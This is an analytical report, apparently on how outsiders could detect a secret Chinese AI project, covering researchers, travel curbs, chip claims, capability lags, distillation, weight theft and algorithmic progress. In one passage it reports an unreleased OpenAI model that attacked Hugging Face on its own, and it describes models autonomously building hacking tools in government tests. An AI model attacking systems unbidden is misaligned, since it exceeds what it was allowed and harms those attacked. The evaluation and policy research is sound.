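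The first three counts come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, and the last comes from The Economist. Credits can overstate or understate the size of a team. Long lists include people who helped only briefly, while DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and left out 53 contributors from its business, compliance, annotation and design teams. A fair guess is that one strong model takes about 150 technical staff, of whom perhaps 20 or 30 understand the whole system.

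China could easily find 150 such people. The Economist sampled 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the largest AI conference, and found that about 37% of the nearly 4,000 authors worked for Chinese organizations. The sample covers about one in nine accepted papers, so perhaps 10,000 researchers from Chinese organizations had work at the conference, allowing for people who wrote several papers. If a secret project took 150 of them, the total would fall by 1.5%, which nobody would notice.

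The chance of a leak also rises with the number of insiders. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, whether by defecting, as insiders in some earlier weapons programs did, or by talking to a journalist. With 148 insiders acting independently, the chance that at least one exposes it within a year is 77%. If AI systems did four-fifths of the work and only 30 people remained, the chance would fall to 26%. The 1% is invented, but analysts would clearly learn less from watching people as AI did more of the research. The AI systems would need chips to run on, though, which would make the project slightly easier to find through its hardware.

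### Following individual careers

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, to reconstruct the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers in June, which brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Most of the people a secret Chinese project would want have therefore never had an American supervisor, colleague or visa file. American intelligence would have to learn about them from inside China.

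The update also contains evidence against one kind of secret project, in which the state moves DeepSeek's best regular authors to secret work full time. DeepSeek had 31 authors who appeared on all five of the original papers, and 31 who appear on all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five. So none of the company's most regular authors had dropped out of its papers by April 2026, as some probably would have after such a move.

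Data on individuals contain errors, however. Zegart and Johnston place 15 DeepSeek authors at American institutions in 2025, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. These are unlikely employers for people building language models in Hangzhou, so the database probably merged researchers who share a name, which happens often with Chinese names in Roman letters. The study also lists Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, among researchers whose careers passed through several countries, whereas The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. Guo may have held a visiting post abroad, or the database may have merged two researchers named Daya Guo.

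Checking people by hand gives cleaner results for a smaller sample. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used personal websites, LinkedIn and similar sources to trace 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and then studied or worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

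Nobody in the sample had vanished, but that does little to rule out secret work by people who return to China. If a quarter of all returnees disappeared into a covert project, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. A public job is also good cover, since a professor at a leading Chinese university could spend most of the week on military work without changing his website.

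The Economist found that 28% of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees at NeurIPS 2025 had returned home, up from 12% in 2019. It warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion while much of America's best talent works in secretive companies. A search for a covert Chinese project would have the same bias, since the project's members would stop appearing in the sample.

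Individual moves are often easier to interpret than totals. Yang Zhilin returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Such moves reveal a company's ambitions and bring in foreign expertise, but they are public. It would be more suspicious if several senior people left known jobs at about the same time and did not turn up anywhere else.

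That evidence could be strong. If there were a 10% chance that each of DeepSeek's 31 regular authors would leave or stop publishing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more doing so in the same year would be about 1 in 1,600. Departures are not really independent, because a new company can hire a whole team, but analysts would normally be able to find that company.

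### Travel limits

In 2026 China began controlling foreign travel by AI staff at private companies. The controls started at DeepSeek, and more companies then began asking top researchers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. On May 26 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at Alibaba, DeepSeek and similar firms needed official approval to go abroad.

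Under border rules that took effect on September 15, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children of restricted AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) relays that report in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* and adds that the measures are not a total ban and may not cover every restricted person's family, and that Beijing plans to add more people over time.

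China's travel restrictions on AI experts are not strong evidence of a secret project, because the government would probably impose the same controls if all of its AI work were commercial. It wants to keep valuable knowledge out of American hands, and it apparently had the same concern in April when it blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots. An outsider could learn much more from a full list of the restricted people, because it would show which work officials consider strategic. But Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* notes that Bloomberg's sources did not specify how widely the restrictions applied or to which roles.

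Travel controls probably matter more for the evidence they prevent. Researchers who stay home don't talk informally with foreign colleagues at conferences, and defecting is harder for someone whose children cannot leave. If travel limits cut each insider's annual chance of exposing the project from 1% to 0.5%, the annual chance of a leak from a team of 148 falls from 77% to 52%.

### Flyorov's missing papers

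The best-known case of an analyst detecting a secret program from missing publications is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a fission bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own program.

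Flyorov was right that the Allies had a nuclear project. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed the project's existence.

But the silence began before the Manhattan Project, which started in 1942. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, describes how physicists tried to stop publication by voluntary agreement in the spring of 1939. Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers kept appearing freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, mainly because of fission. The papers stopped because physicists feared that a bomb was possible, and Flyorov could not have learned from their absence how many people were working on one or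 how far they had got.

His inference was reasonable because physicists in several countries had been publishing eagerly on fission and then stopped at about the same time. Commercial secrecy did not explain the silence in 1942. The war explained part of it, since many physicists had left to work on radar and other weapons, but it would hardly have ended fission papers altogether.

### When silence is normal

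A Chinese analyst who applied Flyorov's method to American AI companies in 2025 would have found many gaps in their published research. Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to a Financial Times report citing seven current and former staff, relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The same report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said that DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. It also said that one researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models.

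The reason was Google's commercial competition with OpenAI. Companies also disclosed less about models that anyone could use. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, and Meta published only a thin one for Llama 4, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

Chinese developers, by contrast, have published more. In 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe, according to The Economist. DeepSeek published papers on V3.2 in December 2025 and on V4 in April 2026. Some of its competitors are less open, and Moonshot has not disclosed Kimi K3's training data. But a Chinese laboratory that stopped publishing would still stand out more than an American one.

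The weight of silence as evidence depends on how often laboratories go quiet for other reasons:

**odds after = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret project ÷ chance of silence if there is none)**

Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a particular laboratory has a secret state project. Suppose also that laboratories with such projects go quiet 90% of the time.

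- If only 2% of laboratories without a secret project go quiet, silence multiplies the odds by 45 and the probability rises from 5% to about 70%.
- If 60% of them go quiet, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and the probability rises to about 7%.

Flyorov was closer to the first case, and anyone watching American companies today is closer to the second. Chinese laboratories fall somewhere in between, but the state could weaken the signal further by keeping a few people publishing as cover. In the second case, if that cut the chance of silence during a secret project to 60%, the same as the chance without one, silence would be no evidence either way.

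### Military papers and purchases

Chinese military researchers also publish on AI. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found that researchers feared American AI could make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. Two authors at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing estimated that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

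A government that believed this would have a strong motive for a secret AI program, but motive is weak evidence that one exists. Military researchers are also unlikely to describe their most sensitive systems in papers that foreigners can read, so such studies are better evidence of the Chinese military's worries than of its capabilities.

Analysts can learn more about hardware from purchases and company records. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) used open sources to identify 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, about half of them operating. At least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in China's AI data center construction had ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under US sanctions, though a tie may be no more than an unrelated contract.

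Tenders can be more specific, because a public notice may state the buyer, the equipment and the delivery date. C4ADS relied partly on Chinese government records to trace smuggled Nvidia chips. But a military unit that wanted to hide a large purchase would have little reason to publish a tender, and it could use chips that a commercial company had already bought.

### The DeepSeek transcript

Insiders sometimes give numbers that outsiders can test. In July 2026 DeepSeek raised money from institutional investors for the first time, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered their questions in private for about four hours. A transcript soon spread online. On July 25 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a planned follow-on round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public, which suggests the transcript is largely genuine.

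In it, Liang says DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked that statement against the chips' speed, power consumption and the amount of text they could process.

Liang's speed comparison is about right. By Cunningham's figures, 16,000 Ascend 910Cs match 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and 16,000 Ascend 950s match about 3,100 to 3,600. Liang's figure of 4,000 falls between the two. It also holds up in H100 equivalents (H100e), since 4,000 Blackwells come to about 10,000 H100e and 16,000 Ascends come to between 8,000 and 12,000, depending on the model.

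The power draw would be ordinary too. Huawei sells the 910C in groups of 384 linked chips, so 16,000 chips would fill about 42 groups and draw about 23 MW, roughly as much as the average Chinese data center in SemiAnalysis's count.

Cunningham then asked whether the chips could handle DeepSeek's workload. From the company's prices and estimated revenue, he put paying customers' demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The chips could process about 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only the larger V4 Pro, so they could plausibly serve those customers. They could also do much of DeepSeek's post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, because that consists largely of running the model many times and scoring its answers.

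For pre-training, the long first stage, Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips is as fast as eight to ten Ascends, so Liang's ratio of four to one doesn't hold. He puts the pre-training of a model like Kimi K3 at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do it in about 49 days. At the same rate, 16,000 would need five months for that model and about 21 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

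That limit is useful, but it applies only to the chips Liang mentioned. DeepSeek also has Nvidia hardware and, according to Cunningham, still appears to reserve it for its most important training runs. Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to exaggerate. A physical check is good for detecting exaggeration, but it cannot detect an omission. If DeepSeek had another 50,000 chips that Liang didn't mention, his statement would still have passed all of these tests.

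### A larger domestic training run

Cunningham applied the same method to a public claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation gives the compute:

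**6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP**

Meituan also said each chip had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C, with 128, and the 950 series, with at least 112. The older 910B has 64, so Meituan probably used that or something similar. If the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei reported for an earlier run on about 6,000 Ascends, 50,000 of them would have finished the training in about a month. Cunningham finds the account feasible and consistent, though Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips ran.

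If the claim is true, Huawei's chips are more useful for a covert project than DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on them suggested. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips could support all the development of a K3-scale model, including experiments, if they were available for much of a year. That would take between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A state could set that many aside, but its commercial developers would notice the shortage.

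### Signs of a project and signs of its size

A leak like Liang's is the most informative of these sources, because it can contain a number that outsiders can check. The disappearance of several leading researchers at once would also be strong evidence, if someone was already tracking them. Silence from a single laboratory is the weakest evidence, at least while companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

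These signals can suggest that a secret project exists, but they hardly bound its size. The same 150 people could work with 10,000 chips or 300,000. The papers on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 credit almost the same number of people, although R1 was made by training V3 further, which took far less compute than training V3. Leaks are more useful only when they include figures, and those figures are usually a minimum, since an insider may not know about the rest of the program or may choose not to mention it. Even if this kind of evidence raised an analyst's estimate of the chance of a secret Chinese project from 5% to 50%, the analyst would still have to work out its maximum size from the count of chips.

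## Tests of released models and the gap to unreleased ones

Chips, buildings and staff are inputs to a model. Once a developer releases the model, outsiders can test the result, and its scores give a floor for the rival's capability. This is easiest for China, because several of its leading developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Analysts usually convert the scores into a lag:

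**lag = date the rival reached a score − date the leader first reached it**

Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 run from about two months to a year. The longest came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

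### From scores to months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No stronger open-weight model came out in the following month, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days.

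The measured lag also depends on which models are matched. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.0, released on June 9, but not Fable 5.1, released on September 1. He counts from Fable 5.1, which gives a lag of 64 days at Kimi's release. Counting from Fable 5.0 would give 148 days. If Anthropic's models improved steadily between the two releases, the true lag is somewhere in between.

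The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

For hacking, CAISI combines many tests into a single score on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

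**odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)**

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91% of the time.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap between K3 and the best American models. One test had 41 tasks built on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers did not give K3's lag in months, and they based its overall score on the browser test alone.

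CAISI's latest assessment, from September 17, covers GLM-5.3. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the same model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The task length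 of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open ones can.

| Estimate | Rival model or group | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November–December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May | best open-weight models | general index | 4 months on average |
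| Mozilla, September | open-weight models | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | general tests | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| IFP, 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models | historical trends | about 8 months |
| Amodei, May | China | most dangerous hacking capabilities | 6–12 months |

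### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from what each test measures. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but the government testers found it far behind at hacking. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything they could do, while Raschka's index covers models as the public could use them.

Tests with published questions make the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. This is likely because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. Even on one set of tests, the measured lag depends on which earlier models count as equals. A reader commenting on the post calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind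 one group of American models and eight or nine behind another. The author agreed and called some of the cutoffs judgment calls.

The estimates also compare different groups. Most compare open-weight with closed models, which only roughly matches comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, so its lag of 177 days doesn't measure China's. Chinese models with private weights are missing from the open-weight group.

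The lag has also changed over time. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed in 2026. Nathan Lambert thought Kimi K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that people had estimated (*Kimi K3*, in his newsletter Interconnects). IFP's eight-month figure is based on historical trends, so it probably reflects some of the older, longer lags.

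IFP used its figure to forecast that by the end of 2026 Chinese organizations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in September that such models had already arrived, because GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete hacking tools on its own. Barry's lag of six to seven months would instead put GLM-5.3, announced in August, level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both assessments could be right, since a model may be able to build such tools, but less reliably than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning about Chinese competitors.

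An analyst worried about underestimating China should start from the shorter lags, because they imply a higher minimum capability. For hacking, a lag of four months is a more cautious assumption than eight.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

The best-documented hidden models are American. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Raschka's comparison excludes restricted models by design, so it would have understated China's distance from the best American model.

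On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so for about seven weeks outsiders knew of a newer Astra model that they could not test. Anthropic's internal model from September, which Kaplan described, still beat every Claude on sale in early December. IFP also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model, which the public learned about because it attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own.

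The known Chinese delays are shorter. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. But these delays start at the announcement, and outsiders rarely learn how long a company had the finished model before then.

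Release delays on both sides change the lag that matters:

**true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − rival's delay**

Suppose American companies hold their best models for three months and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If released Chinese models trail released American ones by Raschka's 64 days, the true lag is about four months. A Chinese developer would then have to hold a model back for about five months to match the best hidden American one, or eleven months if the lag between released models is IFP's eight months.

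Chinese analysts face a harder version of this problem. They can count American chips from Nvidia's accounts and satellite images, but they can infer little about the models from that count. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic had used its whole New Carlisle site for one 100-day run would have overestimated the size of most of its 2026 runs at least twentyfold, and could have discovered the mistake only from Anthropic's own disclosures.

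### What China's open weights imply

A company that publishes its best models soon after finishing them has little room to hide a large lead. Moonshot and Z.ai compete for customers and investors partly through test scores, so keeping a much stronger model private would put them at a disadvantage. The Chinese military also buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). It would have less reason to do so if it had something far better, although a government might use public models for routine work and save a secret one for more important tasks.

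This reasoning applies better to companies than to the state, because a separate state project could combine chips that the companies have to share. Cunningham estimated that a model like Kimi K3 needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. A secret run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days would use about 12 times as much, which is about a year and a half of growth in frontier training compute. The extra compute alone would not produce a year and a half of progress, because much of that progress comes from better methods. Even so, Chinese companies trained the released models with fairly small runs, and a state could carry out a much larger one.

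Chinese developers may also be releasing weights less often. Anthropic writes that they seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* noted that some had already closed their models to make money. It also cited a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

ChinaTalk's four writers estimated the odds of three outcomes when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Claude Mythos: an ordinary release, a limited release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model that the state keeps for itself while the public gets a weakened version. Three of them gave the secret outcome 10% to 20%, and Irene Zhang gave it 45%. She pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, such as its nuclear weapons program, and argued that a model is easier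 to hide than mines and factories. Her main doubt about secrecy was that China has few star researchers and they know one another. A colleague argued that publishing a powerful model would bring small gains to many parties but harm the security state, which does not want to share its hacking tools.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after the two-week delay, even though the model could build hacking tools on its own. This should lower all four estimates of secrecy, but Zhang's need not fall much, because a single release shows little about what Beijing would do with a much stronger model.

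An analyst should worry more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, if the state began approving releases, or if a public model were unusually weak at hacking given its general ability. Any of these would also make the floor set by released models outdated. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were still China's strongest public model a year from now, testing it would reveal little about China's capability at that point.

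### Distillation

A rival can also reach a high level of capability without doing all the training itself. IFP explains that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves much of the compute that the leader spent on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training rewards the successful ones. The rival gets the successful solutions without spending compute on the failed attempts.

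Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and says that, together with loopholes in export controls, it explains how they stay close. Kratsios made the same charge against Moonshot in July. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by talking about self-reliance, which was at most an implicit denial.

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much distillation helps. IFP cites an estimate from the American AI industry that stopping it would add about seven months to the American lead, but does not name the source. Added to IFP's eight months, that would make the lead 15 months. Anthropic's estimate, a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government also tightened export controls, is in the same range. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both figures come from an industry that would benefit from stronger protection, and perhaps from the same company.

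If the seven months are right, distillation loosens any bound based on chips, and an analyst who estimated a Chinese model's capability from its training compute alone would set the limit too low. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so seven months of growth is a factor of about 2.6. Better methods over the same period would increase that factor.

Distillation is limited, however, because a rival can copy only from a model it can query. It could not copy Claude Mythos Preview without access through one of the selected partners. Distillation is therefore much better at keeping a rival close behind the leader's public models than at putting it ahead of them, and a secret project that relied on it would still be behind. The rival also needs enough compute to train a large model of its own, because, as IFP notes, a small model gains less from a large teacher than a model closer to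 the teacher's size does.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights could close the whole gap at once, because the weights are the finished model. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that American companies cannot prevent it. A thief could also take an unreleased model. By Raschka's figures, plus three months for the American release delay, a stolen internal model would put China about five months ahead of its best public model. Using IFP's estimate of the lag instead, it would be eleven months ahead. Counting Chinese chips or searching for training sites would not reveal this gain, because the model would have been trained in America.

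IFP wants the government to build a data center secure enough to resist such theft. It cites an estimate from RAND, a research organization, that a full-scale version would cost $277 million to $345 million.

Chips still limit how much a thief can do with the stolen model. Each running copy has to keep its weights in fast memory. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 20 H100s. One group of chips can serve many users at once, but each answer takes more computation, so the total work a thief can get from the model grows with the number of chips.

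IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. Even if China ran the stolen model on every chip it can use, it could get only about a tenth as much work from it as the United States could from the original. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100e for the end of 2026, so the American total would be about 46 million. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could do about 1/460 of the work of all the American chips together.

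However, China would not need its scarcer training chips if it stole a model. It could run the model on Ascend and H20 chips, alongside ordinary AI services.

How much the limit matters depends on what the state wants to do. The government testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated company network. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running the company's larger model, enough for 31,000 to 48,000 such attempts. If the stolen model needed ten times as much computation per token, the same chips could still support more than 3,000 attempts a day.

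Hacking can also be cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A shortage of chips would therefore do little to stop a state from using a stolen model for espionage, though it would matter much more if the state wanted millions of AI workers.

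AI research lies between those cases. If an American company trains a model that can do AI research without people, IFP expects foreign states to make stealing its weights a priority, because they could use the model to train their own. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to divide it between running the stolen model and running the model's experiments, and would probably fall behind again unless it found better methods or stole the next model too.

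## Studies of algorithmic progress

A state with few chips and no stolen model could still catch up by finding better methods, which outsiders can't track by counting shipments at ports or equipment on roofs. Researchers have often measured how fast methods improve across the field, but rarely how far ahead one developer can get, which is what matters for a secret project.

### Holding the score fixed

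The usual way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a test score, find the least training compute that reached it at two dates, and divide:

**efficiency gain = compute needed at the earlier date ÷ compute needed at the later date**

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, with one 44th of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

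For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, though at 95% confidence the halving time could be as short as 4.5 months or as long as 14.3. This is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training.

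That estimate is out of date, and it was less precise than it looked. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, reports that newer data widened the estimate's interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho's best guess, counting all training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

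Other estimates are both higher and lower than the original threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the training run that used the least compute to reach each level of a general capability index. Its headline estimate is 60-fold, although Ho lists its author's considered guess as 20-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also holds the training data and model size fixed and finds only 1.6-fold. A 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues is close to threefold.

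| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | methods at fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, with newer data | pre-training | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pre-training | 3× (2–40×) |
| Ho, 2026 | all training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI, considered guess | mostly pre-training | 20× (2–200×) |

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary partly because data is sparse. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a trend fitted to only a few models can have an absurd slope. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace over a year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

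The estimates also count different things. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the measured gain, and some of it comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Studies that hold the score fixed normally count only the student's compute. Distillation mainly helps a rival keep up, so the rate used to estimate a hidden lead should exclude it. That favors a figure nearer to three than to twenty.

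The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill argued that this could make progress look as much as nine times faster than it was. The same assumption means that the model can't show how far one developer leads another.

### Why prices fall faster

Roodman and Bye found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. The longer report behind it, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

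In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. This fall in cost was faster than the 13-fold average because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold a year two years later.

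The price of running a finished model can fall while training efficiency stands still, because chips get cheaper, developers distill expensive models into small ones, or sellers cut their margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* adds that price cuts from competition will stop once the market reaches the competitive price, while technical progress could go on much longer.

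One way to separate these effects is to look only at open models, which many companies can host, and to adjust for falling hardware prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper led by Hans Gundlach, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that about threefold a year remained after both corrections. The same post compares this with the eight-month halving and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, while the 2024 study measured the compute needed to pre-train them.

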